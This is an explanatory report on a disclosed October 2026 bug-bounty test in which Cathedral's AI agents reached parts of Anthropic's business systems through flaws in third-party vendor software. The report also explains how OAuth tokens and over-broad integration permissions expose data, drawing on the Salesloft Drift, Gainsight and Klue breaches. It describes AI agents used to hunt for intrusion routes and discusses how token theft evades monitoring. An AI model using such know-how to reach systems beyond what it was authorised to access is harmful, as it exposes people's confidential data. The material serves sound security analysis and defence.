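# How AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software (reported October 2026)

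## What was reported in October 2026, and how do we know it?

On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, had found ways into the internal business systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours and got in through flaws in business software made by other companies. The data they could reach included salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and workplace messages on Slack. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had got into a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or the models themselves. Cathedral was testing under a scheme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find security flaws, so this was a disclosed security test, not a criminal attack. The two companies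 still disagree about how much the findings matter and whether Cathedral followed the scheme's rules.

### The terms

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as probing a website, with little human direction. Cathedral's agents were looking for security flaws, which are mistakes in the design or setup of software that let outsiders do what only authorised users should be able to do.

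They found them in third-party software, which is software that one company uses but another makes and usually runs. The company that makes or runs it is the vendor. Few companies write their own tools for recruiting or keeping track of customers, and these tools are of little use without access to the company's records. Companies therefore give them access through an integration, a standing connection that lets one piece of software read or change data in another.

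"Business systems" here means the systems for sales, human resources, IT and internal messages, as distinct from those that train AI models or serve them to users. Much of the argument between the two companies depends on this distinction, because AI companies keep what they guard most closely, their model weights, in the training and serving systems. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes them as the most sensitive AI asset a company has.

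A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers who find and report security flaws within published rules. Researchers who follow those rules may attack systems that would otherwise be off limits to them.

### Cathedral, Anthropic and what each had at stake

Cathedral's founders are four former staffers of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the now-disbanded federal office associated with Elon Musk. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, names them as Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein. The company came to public notice only in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*, reported then that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital had led the investment, and that Cathedral was building AI-driven cyber attack and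 defence tools for the US military. Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, investors from those two firms and allies of President Trump, sit on its board.

The fullest retelling of the Post's article is in Chinese, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). It adds that Cathedral sells to businesses as well as to government, and that three federal agencies have recently signed cybersecurity contracts with it. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the Post about the contracts, and also said that the administration was working with Cathedral to play through conflict scenarios involving AI. The retelling doesn't include the agencies' names or the contract amounts.

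Cathedral had a commercial reason to want a striking result. It sells AI-driven security and had launched three months earlier, and getting into one of the world's best-known AI companies in half a day is very good advertising for such a firm. People familiar with the matter told the Post that Cathedral targeted Anthropic to highlight the security problems of leading American AI developers. That is a respectable aim for a security researcher, but it also promotes what Cathedral sells.

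Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, according to Yildirim, who cites Reuters. Kliger had been the Pentagon's chief data officer after leaving DOGE. The dispute, earlier in 2026, was over the use of Anthropic's technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demands. The Pentagon then barred Anthropic's products from federal systems. Kliger's role in the dispute is unclear from the coverage, and none of it offers evidence that the dispute affected the test, but his history with Anthropic is still relevant when weighing Cathedral's account.

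Anthropic had reasons to want the story to stay small. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public document that a company must file before it sells shares on an American exchange, is dated 26 October, the same day as the Post's article. The Associated Press covered the filing under the headline *Anthropic Files for Potentially the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026). The filing lists the company's dispute with the Pentagon among its risks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. A report of strangers reading Anthropic's salary data was bad publicity on the day of the filing. However, a company that lies about a security failure during a share offering takes a serious legal risk, so Anthropic's flat denials carry somewhat more weight than an ordinary press statement would.

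Cathedral has an interest in a large finding and Anthropic in a small one, so each company is most believable where it concedes something. Anthropic conceded that outsiders got into its systems. Cathedral does not claim in any of the fuller accounts that its agents reached model weights or customers' conversations, although that would have been a far bigger story.

### The order of events

| Date (2026) | Event |
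|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft of its share-offering document |
| 22–23 July | The press reports Cathedral's launch and funding |
| Not public | Cathedral runs its test |
| October, before the 26th | Cathedral reports its findings to Anthropic through the testing scheme |
| 26 October | The Washington Post publishes its story; Anthropic's public filing bears the same date |
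| 26–29 October | Other outlets retell the Post's story |
| 19 November | Anthropic makes its stock market debut |

The June entry comes from a notice in which Anthropic (2026) said that the step gave it the option of going public once the regulator had finished its review. The coverage contains no evidence about whether anyone timed the Post's story to the October filing.

Retellings give three versions of when Cathedral told Anthropic. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral disclosed the exercise on 26 October. The opening line of the account in 凤凰网 gives 29 October, the day that article appeared. Further down, the same article reports Cathedral as saying that it disclosed its findings through the testing scheme "earlier this month". The last version is almost certainly right. By the time the Post published, Anthropic could already say that it had closed the routes in, switched off the affected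 software, waited for the vendors to confirm a fix and switched the software back on, which it could hardly have done in a day. The test itself must have come before the disclosure, but neither company has given its date.

The Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's account, and as of early December 2026 the company does not appear to have published a final version. No vendor appears to have come forward either. News coverage of the test seems to have stopped by the end of October.

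Two other stories from the same months are easy to confuse with this one. In September hackers used Claude, Anthropic's own product, to help them get into its main rival, OpenAI. Yildirim describes this as a "so-called ethical hack" that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. On 25 November, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that a firm, Alt Security, had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Alt Security has no reported connection with Cathedral, and its researchers did not report getting into Anthropic's own systems. The article drew on the same public interest, since it came out days after Anthropic's stock market debut at a value of about $2 trillion, but it is not a follow-up to the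 October test.

### Where the information comes from

Almost all public information about the test comes from one newspaper article. The Post's reporters read Cathedral's draft report, asked Anthropic about its contents, had one outside expert review it and spoke to several anonymous sources. Other outlets then repeated the Post's findings. Yildirim asked Anthropic for comment but had no answer by the time of publication. Five articles that agree about the 12 hours are therefore repeating the Post or each other, not confirming the figure independently.

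The draft report is the only source for what the agents did from the attacker's side. Cathedral, which wrote the draft, has not released it, and its spokesperson declined to comment. The public therefore knows Cathedral's case mostly through the passages the Post chose to quote or paraphrase. If Cathedral publishes a final version, it may differ from the draft on the points in dispute.

Anthropic's statement is the best corroboration available, because the company could know what happened on its own systems and it confirmed the central fact against its own interest. The statement is weaker evidence for the limits of the access. Anthropic presumably has the logs that would show what the agents opened, but it has published none of them, and nobody outside the company has reported checking its denials.

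The outside expert was Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at Cognition, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and formerly director of the Stanford Internet Observatory. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. He also called the risk of connecting third-party applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone. Stamos is the only named person in the coverage who speaks for neither company, and his opinion is good evidence that the findings are plausible and serious. But he was reviewing Cathedral's write-up, and nothing in the coverage suggests that he examined Anthropic's systems, so his opinion cannot establish what the agents reached.

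Most retellings have not been cautious enough about the senior official's remark. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the official as saying that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The worry may well be sound, but the official spoke anonymously and belongs to an administration that was buying Cathedral's services and had been in open conflict with Anthropic.

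The Chinese retelling is the most detailed account, and some of its details are missing from the versions by Yildirim and Chowdhary, such as that Anthropic informed federal officials and that it disabled the affected software until the vendors had confirmed a fix. The retelling is a translated summary of the Post's report, and the muddled date in its first line shows that it can contain errors. The added details fit everything else that Anthropic is reported to have said, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but their exact wording may not be reliable.

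As the story spread, coverage tended to leave out the bug bounty. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026), both published on 28 October, don't mention it in their headlines. *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), from the Spanish news agency, describes the access as unauthorised and never mentions the bounty. Someone who read only those headlines or the Europa Press article would picture a break-in by criminals, or perhaps by a hostile competitor.

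"Breach" is partly accurate, because outsiders did get at confidential data through flaws that a criminal could also have found. But the word leaves out that Anthropic invites outsiders to attempt such tests and that Cathedral reported what it found. Whether the test was "unauthorised" is harder to judge, because Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, and its permission covers only conduct that follows them. Still, Anthropic's complaint is that a participant in its programme misbehaved, and it does not call the test a crime in any of the accounts. Outlets describe the programme differently. Chowdhary calls it an authorised "vulnerability disclosure program", Yildirim says it rewards researchers, and 凤凰网 uses the Chinese term for a bug bounty.

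### What the two companies agree on, and what they do not

There is no real dispute about the outline of the event. Cathedral's agents got into some of Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems through flaws in third-party software, not by defeating software that Anthropic had written. Cathedral was working under the bounty and told Anthropic what it had found, and the routes it used are now closed. Both companies back these points despite their opposed interests, so the points are about as firm as a story with one original source allows.

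Other claims come only from Cathedral. One is the figure of under 12 hours, which several outlets put in their headlines. Anthropic has not disputed it in any of the fuller accounts, but says that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both statements can be true, since the 12 hours may cover only the time the agents spent on the route that worked. Cathedral also says that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, as good practice in security research requires. It concludes that the test exposed a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology.

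Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It says it has no evidence that anyone other than Cathedral exploited the flaws, which does not rule out that someone did. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security and of failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems. Anthropic also says that the agents never touched Claude conversations, source code or model weights, which is the assurance that matters most to its customers. This claim also rests on Anthropic's word alone, but it is easier to accept than the others because Cathedral had a strong incentive to contradict it and is not reported to have done so.

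Nobody has made public the draft, the date of the test, or any log from either side. The fuller accounts leave out which AI model drove the agents and how much help the agents had from people. The largest gap concerns the software because, as Chowdhary notes, nobody has publicly named the vendors or the specific flaws. Cathedral says it has notified the vendors and is withholding their identities for security reasons.

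## How did the agents get in, and whose software was it?

The agents got in through flaws in ordinary software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. Cathedral, Anthropic and the vendors presumably all know whose software it was, but none of them has said publicly. Cathedral's and Anthropic's statements are consistent enough to put the main events in order.

### The route, step by step

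| Step | Who says so |
|---|---|
| Cathedral spends several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, and fails | Anthropic |
| Cathedral turns to third-party business software | Anthropic |
| The agents find flaws in products for administration and sales | Cathedral, in its draft report; Anthropic agrees that the flaws were in third-party software |
| The flaws lead to data in Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems | Both companies |

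Anthropic is the only source for the failed attempts. Its claim is probably true, although it suits the company by implying that the software its own engineers wrote withstood the attacks. Attempts to break into a company's software usually leave traces in its logs, so Anthropic was in a position to know, and most testers would try the direct way first. No outlet reports a denial from Cathedral, but its spokesperson declined to comment, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence.

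A few days without success is only modest evidence that Anthropic's own software is secure. Cathedral may have given up because it found nothing, or because it had thought of an easier target. Nobody has said which of the company's own software it attacked, a category that would include Claude's website, the interface that outside developers use and any tools that Anthropic wrote for its staff.

It is also unclear whether people or the agents decided to switch to third-party tools after the direct attack failed. 凤凰网 reports that Cathedral turned to those tools, and Yildirim writes that "the researchers" had failed at the direct attack. Neither mentions the agents at this point, but both are paraphrasing a newspaper's paraphrase, so their wording may not show who decided. If people chose the new target, they made the decision that the rest of the test depended on. No one has explained how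 Cathedral knew which products Anthropic uses, though outsiders can often work this out from job adverts, vendors' customer lists or public login pages.

According to 凤凰网's account of the draft report, the flaws were in software that Anthropic and a number of other companies use for administrative and sales tasks. Chowdhary lists tools for administration, sales, HR and IT. The shorter description is safer because Anthropic confirmed that outsiders had reached its sales, HR and IT systems, and Chowdhary's list may mix the flawed products with the systems reached through them. A flaw in a sales product could expose HR records if the product was connected to them.

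The coverage gives the least detail on how the agents got from the flaws to the data. The data may have been stored in the flawed products, as job offers are in a recruiting tool, or the agents may have used a product's integrations to reach data held elsewhere. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* describes the agents as searching for routes in applications connected to Anthropic's internal systems, which suggests they used integrations. Europa Press quotes Alex Stamos, the outside expert who read the draft for the Post, on the risk of connecting third-party applications to company systems, a risk he probably wouldn't have stressed if the connections had played no part. Neither article describes how the agents reached the data.

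### What "under 12 hours" measures

According to the draft report, the agents took under 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information. Yildirim words it this way in the body of the article, and 凤凰网 has nearly the same wording. Other versions differ on what happened in that time. According to the summary at the top of the Le Monde Informatique article, Cathedral identified flaws within 12 hours, which is an earlier stage than finding a path to data. Europa Press writes that the agents gained access after running for less than 12 hours. Tangermann goes furthest, writing that the agents got the meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages all within that time.

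The draft report supports only the claim that the agents found a route to salary records, not that they followed it and collected the records. The difference may be small in practice, because a tester often has to follow a path some way to be sure that it leads anywhere.

When the 12 hours started matters more. If Anthropic is right that the failed attempts went on for several days, the 12-hour figure almost certainly excludes them. Le Monde Informatique also concludes that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase of the search, but this is the outlet's own inference, which Cathedral has not confirmed.

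Anthropic said the failed attempts took "several days", so the total time can only be estimated roughly. If that means three days, or 72 hours, adding up to 12 more gives a total of up to 84 hours, about seven times the figure in the headlines. Two days would make the total up to 60 hours, and five days up to 132. These estimates assume that the days were whole and that Cathedral went straight from one target to the next. If it took a break in between, the time from start to finish was longer.

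The two companies' statements could also both be true if people made the failed attempts by hand and Cathedral started the agents only afterwards. In that case, the agents worked for only 12 hours in total and had no part in the earlier failures. If the agents did take part in the failed attempts, they failed for several days before succeeding in half a day. The coverage doesn't settle which happened, which makes it harder to judge how capable the agents are.

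For a company that relies on the same business software, the 12 hours is the relevant figure, because an attacker who already knew where to look could skip the failed days. The longer total, about half a week, is the fair figure for how long Anthropic as a whole held out against Cathedral. It is still short, but less startling than 12 hours. It is also closer to what the senior administration official quoted by the Post was talking about. 凤凰网 reports that the official was shocked at how little time it took to get into the sensitive systems of such a company.

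The 12-hour figure measures elapsed time, not effort. Ten agents working in parallel for 12 hours do 120 hours of work. The number of agents, the cost of running them, and any preparation people did beforehand are not public.

### Why the vendors remain unnamed

Cathedral says it is withholding the vendors' names for security reasons. As of early December 2026, no outlet appears to have named them, and no vendor appears to have published a security notice that mentions the test. A vendor could have published one without mentioning Cathedral or Anthropic, but outsiders could not match it to this case because they do not know what kind of flaw was involved. There may also be no notice at all. Vendors publish them largely so that customers will install a repaired version, and a vendor that runs the software on its own machines can often repair it for all customers itself.

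Silence of this length is normal, because researchers who find a flaw usually give the vendor a fixed period to repair it before they publish the details. Anthropic's limit for flaws it finds in other people's software is currently 90 days. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a cut to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026), the change applies from 2027 and is being made because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

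None of this binds Cathedral, which has not said whether it works to a deadline. If it told the vendors in October, at about the time it told Anthropic, and gave them 90 days, the details would be due between the end of December 2026 and late January 2027. It would be a mistake to draw conclusions from their absence before then.

The security argument is weaker than it was in October, however, because Anthropic says the vendors have confirmed a fix, and researchers often feel free to publish once that has happened. Alt Security, whose separate findings Matthews reported in November, had publicly identified five flaws that already had fixes, while many of the dozens it had disclosed only in private were still waiting for one. Cathedral may have a good reason to hold back for longer. For example, other customers may still have settings to change, or the vendors may have asked for more time.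 But a number of companies use these products, and some may have been open to the same attack. While Cathedral holds back, they can't find out unless their vendor has told them privately.

In April 2026, in a separate incident that is easy to confuse with this one, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted AI model with strong cybersecurity skills. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, quotes the company as saying that the reported access came through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Those outsiders wanted to use an AI model, and the incident came three months before the press first reported on Cathedral. Nothing in the coverage connects the two incidents.

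### Why the data does not give the names away

The agents reached Slack messages, but that doesn't show whether the flaw was in Slack or in another product. Companies routinely let other products read their Slack messages. A search tool, a note-taking assistant or a program that posts sales updates may have permission to do so, and a flaw in any of them could expose the messages even if Slack itself had no flaw.

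People suspect Slack partly because it is the only outside business product used by Anthropic that the fuller accounts name. 凤凰网 also reports that an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had criticised the company for relying on conventional business software, and had objected to powerful AI being launched from a private company's Slack. The employee was objecting to a private company making such decisions and did not report a flaw in Slack. The objection also came before the test became public.

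The other data doesn't identify the software either. A salary figure might be in a payroll system, a recruiting tool, a signed offer letter, a spreadsheet or a message between two managers. A meeting transcript starts out in the product that recorded the meeting, but staff may then attach it to a customer's record or save it to a shared drive. Even a reader with a complete list of the software Anthropic buys could not identify the flawed products from the data alone. The agents might have reached everything through one product with many integrations or through several products with one integration each.

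### The missing technical details

The number of vendors is unknown, though more than one seems more likely. Most outlets write "vendors", and Le Monde Informatique uses the plural in French. Chinese reports are less clear because Chinese nouns do not usually mark the plural, and Tangermann writes that Cathedral hacked "a business software". There was more than one flaw, because Anthropic's spokesperson referred to "these vulnerabilities".

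No one has said what type of flaws they were. The possibilities include a programming mistake, an overly broad permission, and an access token (a digital key that lets a program use an account without anyone typing a password each time) left where outsiders could find it. The only real clue is that Anthropic kept the software switched off until the vendors had confirmed a fix. This suggests that at least part of the fault lay in the vendors' products, and that Anthropic could not have fixed that part by changing its own settings.

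It is also not publicly known whether the agents chained the flaws, using what they gained from one to exploit the next. If they did, fixing any one flaw would have stopped that attack, but if each flaw was a separate way in, Anthropic would have stayed exposed until the last one was fixed. Yildirim writes of "ways into" the company's systems, which sounds more like separate routes, but a reporter could use the same words for a single entry point that led to several kinds of data.

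Cathedral has not said which AI models ran the agents. They could have been a commercial company's models, models whose weights anyone can download, or models Cathedral trained or adapted itself. The answer would affect how easily someone else could repeat the attack.

It is equally unclear how much people steered the agents. Chowdhary calls them "autonomous", but no other detail in the article supports the word. Le Monde Informatique describes their job more narrowly, as automating the search for routes in, so people may have done the rest. Someone at Cathedral evidently chose Anthropic as the target and started the agents. Staff may then have left the agents alone until they reported a result, or may have read the output as it came in, told the agents which leads to follow and taken over once a route looked promising. Either would fit the reported time of "under 12 hours".

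## How can a flaw in a vendor's product expose its customer's data?

Nobody has published which kind of weakness let Cathedral's agents reach Anthropic's data. Four kinds are common. The vendor may hold the customer's data and have a flaw in its service. Someone may steal an access token that the vendor uses to reach data held elsewhere. The customer may have given an integration more permission than it needs, which can make a theft much larger. Or the customer may have chosen a wrong setting, so that the vendor's software exposes records even though it is working as designed. A single incident can involve several of these.

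### How an integration works

Suppose a company uses an online tool to transcribe its meetings. (This example is invented and is not a guess about Anthropic's software.) The tool has to read staff calendars to know when meetings take place. It is more useful if it can also post summaries in the company's messaging service and attach transcripts to the right customer's record in the sales database. The company could give the tool a password for each system, but the tool could then do everything the password's owner can.

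Most business software uses a standard called OAuth instead. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, a notice from the body that oversees American brokerage firms, defines OAuth as a way for users to give other applications access to their data without sharing login credentials. An employee of the company, often an administrator, sees a page listing what the tool would be able to read or change, and approves the access. The calendar service then gives the tool an access token, which the tool sends with every request. The service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then sends the data. It often doesn't check whether the program sending the token is the one it was issued to.

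Access tokens usually expire quickly. So that the employee doesn't have to keep approving the connection, the service also issues a refresh token, which the tool can exchange for new access tokens. Oasis Security's *The Gainsight*, a security vendor's blog post about one of the thefts described below, says refresh tokens often last up to 90 days and compares stealing one to stealing a long-term password. A stolen token is slightly worse, because someone who signs in with a stolen password may still have to enter a code from the owner's phone. A program that presents a token usually doesn't, since the employee passed that check when approving the connection.

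The vendor stores all its customers' tokens. If it has 1,000 customers with three connections each, it holds 3,000 sets of tokens that give access to other companies' data, and one break-in at the vendor may expose them all.

### A flaw in the vendor's own service

The transcription tool stores its customers' transcripts on the vendor's computers. A flaw in the tool's website can let strangers read them without touching the customer's network. The customer's defences don't detect this because they monitor only the customer's systems. The vendor can see it in its logs, if it keeps good ones, and only the vendor can repair the flaw.

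A flaw in a vendor's product does not always lead to theft. The security firm Rapid7 reported flaws in Gainsight Assist, a product from a company whose software helps businesses look after their customers. Gainsight had repaired the code by 6 March 2026 and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Anthropic says the vendor also repaired the problem that outsiders found in the Cathedral test, but in that case Cathedral's agents reached a customer's data.

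OpenAI fared worse in November 2025 with Mixpanel, an analytics company it used to study how people behaved on its website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that Mixpanel found hackers had used a fraudulent text message to get into some of its internal systems. The hackers then exported data about Mixpanel's customers' users. The cause was not a flaw in Mixpanel's product, but the result for OpenAI was much the same as if it had been, because Mixpanel held the data.

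OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the attacker may have taken names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites and account IDs. It says the attacker got no chats, passwords, payment details or keys to OpenAI's services. Its first version mentioned only users of the developer service. In December OpenAI added that the incident had also affected some ChatGPT users, who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the developer site.

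OpenAI does not say how many people were affected. Mixpanel said that the attack had affected a limited number of its customers. *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack* (Paganini, 2025) treats this as an attempt to play the incident down. OpenAI stresses that its own systems were not breached, and nothing in the coverage contradicts that. But because the breach was in Mixpanel's systems, OpenAI could not work out for itself what data had been taken. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and sent the affected data on 25 November, more than two weeks after noticing the attack. OpenAI informed the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

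### A stolen access token

A thief with the transcription tool's tokens can go directly to the calendar service, the messaging service or the sales database. The vendor may notice the theft. The service that holds the data can see someone using the token, and so can the customer if it collects and reads that service's logs. Any of the three can usually cancel a token once they know it has been stolen, but only the vendor can fix the flaw that exposed it.

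The customer's defences may miss the theft because the thief's activity looks like the integration's. Microsoft (2026) studied a series of such campaigns against users of Salesforce, a widely used online database for sales and customer records. The activity often looked the same as an integration's normal work and set off none of the usual alarms about suspicious sign-ins. Microsoft sells a product meant to catch this activity, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. But it had trouble telling who was using a connection itself, and later found that two of the internet addresses it had reported as suspicious belonged to a researcher.

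#### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat tool from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Salesloft's customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases and, in some cases, to their email. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store program code. From there the attacker moved into the cloud systems that ran Drift and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Salesloft did not explain how the attacker got into the GitHub account, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*.

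The thefts from customers came later, from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025). The investigators found that the attacker had copied large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases and then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The attacker also deleted some of the jobs used for the copying, but the logs survived. No flaw in Salesforce's main software explained the theft. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens.

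Salesloft cut the connections too late to protect Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare (2025) says it learned that it was a victim on 23 August, after the connections had been cut. Its customers had sometimes pasted logs, tokens or passwords into their requests for help, and Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own services in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. If Cloudflare had replaced them more slowly, a break-in at Salesloft could have led through Drift, Salesforce and Cloudflare to companies that had never bought anything from Salesloft.

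Elastic, a search software company, also used Drift, but its loss was much smaller. Elastic found that its Salesforce data was untouched and that the incident had exposed one email account. Larsen and colleagues explain that damage of this kind stayed small because the attacker could read only Google email accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, the site counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The true number of victims probably lies in between, because the first figure includes companies that may have lost nothing and the second leaves out those that kept quiet or had not finished checking.

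#### Gainsight, November 2025

Gainsight's tokens were much older. On 19 November 2025 Salesforce told Gainsight that someone was using its integration's tokens from computers that were not Gainsight's. The next day a person or group claiming to be the attackers emailed a file of 285 tokens to Mandiant, Google's incident investigation business. Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* says the newest token dated from August 2023 and the oldest from October 2017. The attackers had tested about 250 of them in bulk on 22 October to see which still worked.

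Mandiant and the security firm CrowdStrike never found out where the tokens had come from. The tokens were at least two years old, but Gainsight's logs went back only one year. The investigators found no evidence in them that the tokens had leaked from Gainsight's systems, but logs that started so late were unlikely to contain any. Gainsight therefore proceeded as if the tokens had leaked from its own systems. It blames the incident on tokens that stayed valid too long, and says that such long-lived tokens are common across the industry.

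The dates of the thefts are also uncertain. Gainsight says the tokens were mainly used between 16 and 19 November, but according to FINRA, Salesforce confirmed unauthorised access from 23 October. The earlier date is the safer one for companies checking their logs. FINRA also warned brokerage firms that had never bought Gainsight's software, because one of their vendors might be using it and holding their data.

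Published accounts disagree on the number of victims. Gainsight's chief executive, Chuck Ganapathi, wrote that the company knew of "only a handful" whose data the attackers had affected, CyberScoop reported. Cybersecurity Dive contrasted this with researchers' statement that they were investigating more than 200 cases. Neither count fits Gainsight's statement that only about 23% of the 285 tokens, or roughly 66, were still in its systems in late November. More than 200 thefts would be possible only if Salesforce had kept accepting many tokens that Gainsight had already replaced, or if some victims' tokens were missing from the file. The larger count may simply include every company that might have been at risk, but the reports don't settle this.

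#### Klue, June 2026

The best documented case of 2026 is the breach at Klue, which sells information about business competitors and connects to its customers' sales software. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June to add unauthorised code to the service that ran Klue's integrations. The code collected customers' tokens, including refresh tokens for Salesforce.

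The stolen GitHub token should no longer have existed. Huntress, a security company and one of the victims, traced the break-in to a long-unused credential that Klue had created for an integration it later abandoned, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. NHIMG, a site about the security of machine credentials, reports that Klue said it had given the credential to another company in 2022 for a limited trial. CrowdStrike could not establish how the attacker had obtained it.

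FINRA writes that Klue detected the breach on 12 June, but Klue writes in its own summary that Salesforce alerted it that day. Klue's version is more believable because it credits another company with the discovery. Klue cancelled all its customers' tokens and sent a general alert on 13 June, according to Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026). Victims began receiving emails demanding money three days later.

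Two days is a quick response by the standards of these cases, but the attacker copied data faster than that. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes nearly 1,000 requests for data within 15 minutes and says the theft lasted more than six hours at some victims. Datadog notes that Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so 1,000 requests could yield up to 2 million records in those 15 minutes. The real total was surely lower, because many requests return less than the maximum and some of the attacker's requests failed.

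Klue has not published the number of victims. FINRA says more than a dozen organisations have confirmed they were affected, including security companies such as LastPass, BeyondTrust and Recorded Future. NHIMG found a claim that 195 customers were affected, but it came from an extortion group, which benefits from a high number. The attackers mostly took business contacts, price quotes and sales messages.

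### More permission than the job requires

Datadog found that some of the attacker's requests in the Klue case failed, even with a valid token, because the account behind the integration lacked permission to read the data. The data a stolen token exposes therefore depends partly on the access the customer gave the integration when approving the connection.

The invented company with the transcription tool has 200 employees and 100 weeks of records. Each week, every employee has 10 calendar entries and sends 100 messages, which adds up to 200,000 entries and 2 million messages. The sales database holds 60,000 records.

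Only the 20 people in the sales team use the tool. It needs their calendars for the next two weeks, which is 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 entries. It has to post summaries in the messaging service but doesn't need to read messages there. To match the people in a meeting to the right customer, it needs the names and email addresses of the 3,000 contacts in current deals.

| Data a thief could read with the tool's tokens | Broad permission | Narrow permission |
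|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries | 200,000 | 400 |
| Messages | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Sales records | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 2,260,000 | 3,400 |

With broad permission the thief can read about 665 times as many records, even though the tool, its job and the stolen tokens are the same. The narrow column is a best case, because many services don't let a company limit access so precisely. If the calendar service can limit the tool to 20 people but not to two weeks, the thief gets all 20,000 of those people's entries and the total rises to 23,000, which is still only about 1% of the broad total.

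The vendor's computers also hold 4,000 transcripts of the company's meetings, assuming each salesperson records two a week. Narrow permissions don't protect these, because the vendor already has them. A break-in that yielded both the tokens and the transcripts would expose 7,400 records under narrow permissions and 2,264,000 under broad ones.

Counts like these measure how far access reaches, not how much harm it could do. Exposing one message that contains a password may do more damage than exposing 50,000 business contacts, as Cloudflare's 104 tokens suggest. A narrow permission can also be dangerous. The transcription tool can't read messages, but a thief with its token could still post a false one in the company's name.

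Two companies with the same vendor can have very different amounts at risk, as Cloudflare and Elastic did. Chowdhary writes about the Cathedral test that every company buying software from vendors now has "the same exposed surface", but this is true only in the loose sense that all of them have some exposure.

The customer's administrators can usually find excess permissions in the list of approved integrations, and the vendor knows what its product requests. The customer can fix the problem by approving fewer permissions, unless the product requires the full set. Security monitoring tends to miss excess permissions because an employee approved the access and nothing goes wrong until somebody steals the token.

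Old connections add to the risk. Microsoft notes that companies often create applications for temporary use and rarely remove them, and the applications keep their permissions. If the invented company stops using its transcription tool but never cancels the tokens, a flaw in the tool could still expose the company's data.

### A wrong setting

Suppose an administrator at the invented company lets anyone with the link open the transcripts, so that customers can read them without an account. A year later, someone posts a link to the whole folder on a public page. Strangers can now read all 4,000 transcripts, though the vendor's product has no flaw and nobody has stolen anything.

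A customer who checks can see a wrong setting and correct it in minutes. The vendor may see it too, but can't always tell whether it was a mistake or deliberate. Monitoring for break-ins may not raise an alert, because the software is granting access that its settings allow. The person who chose the setting may also have left the company, or may never have understood what it did.

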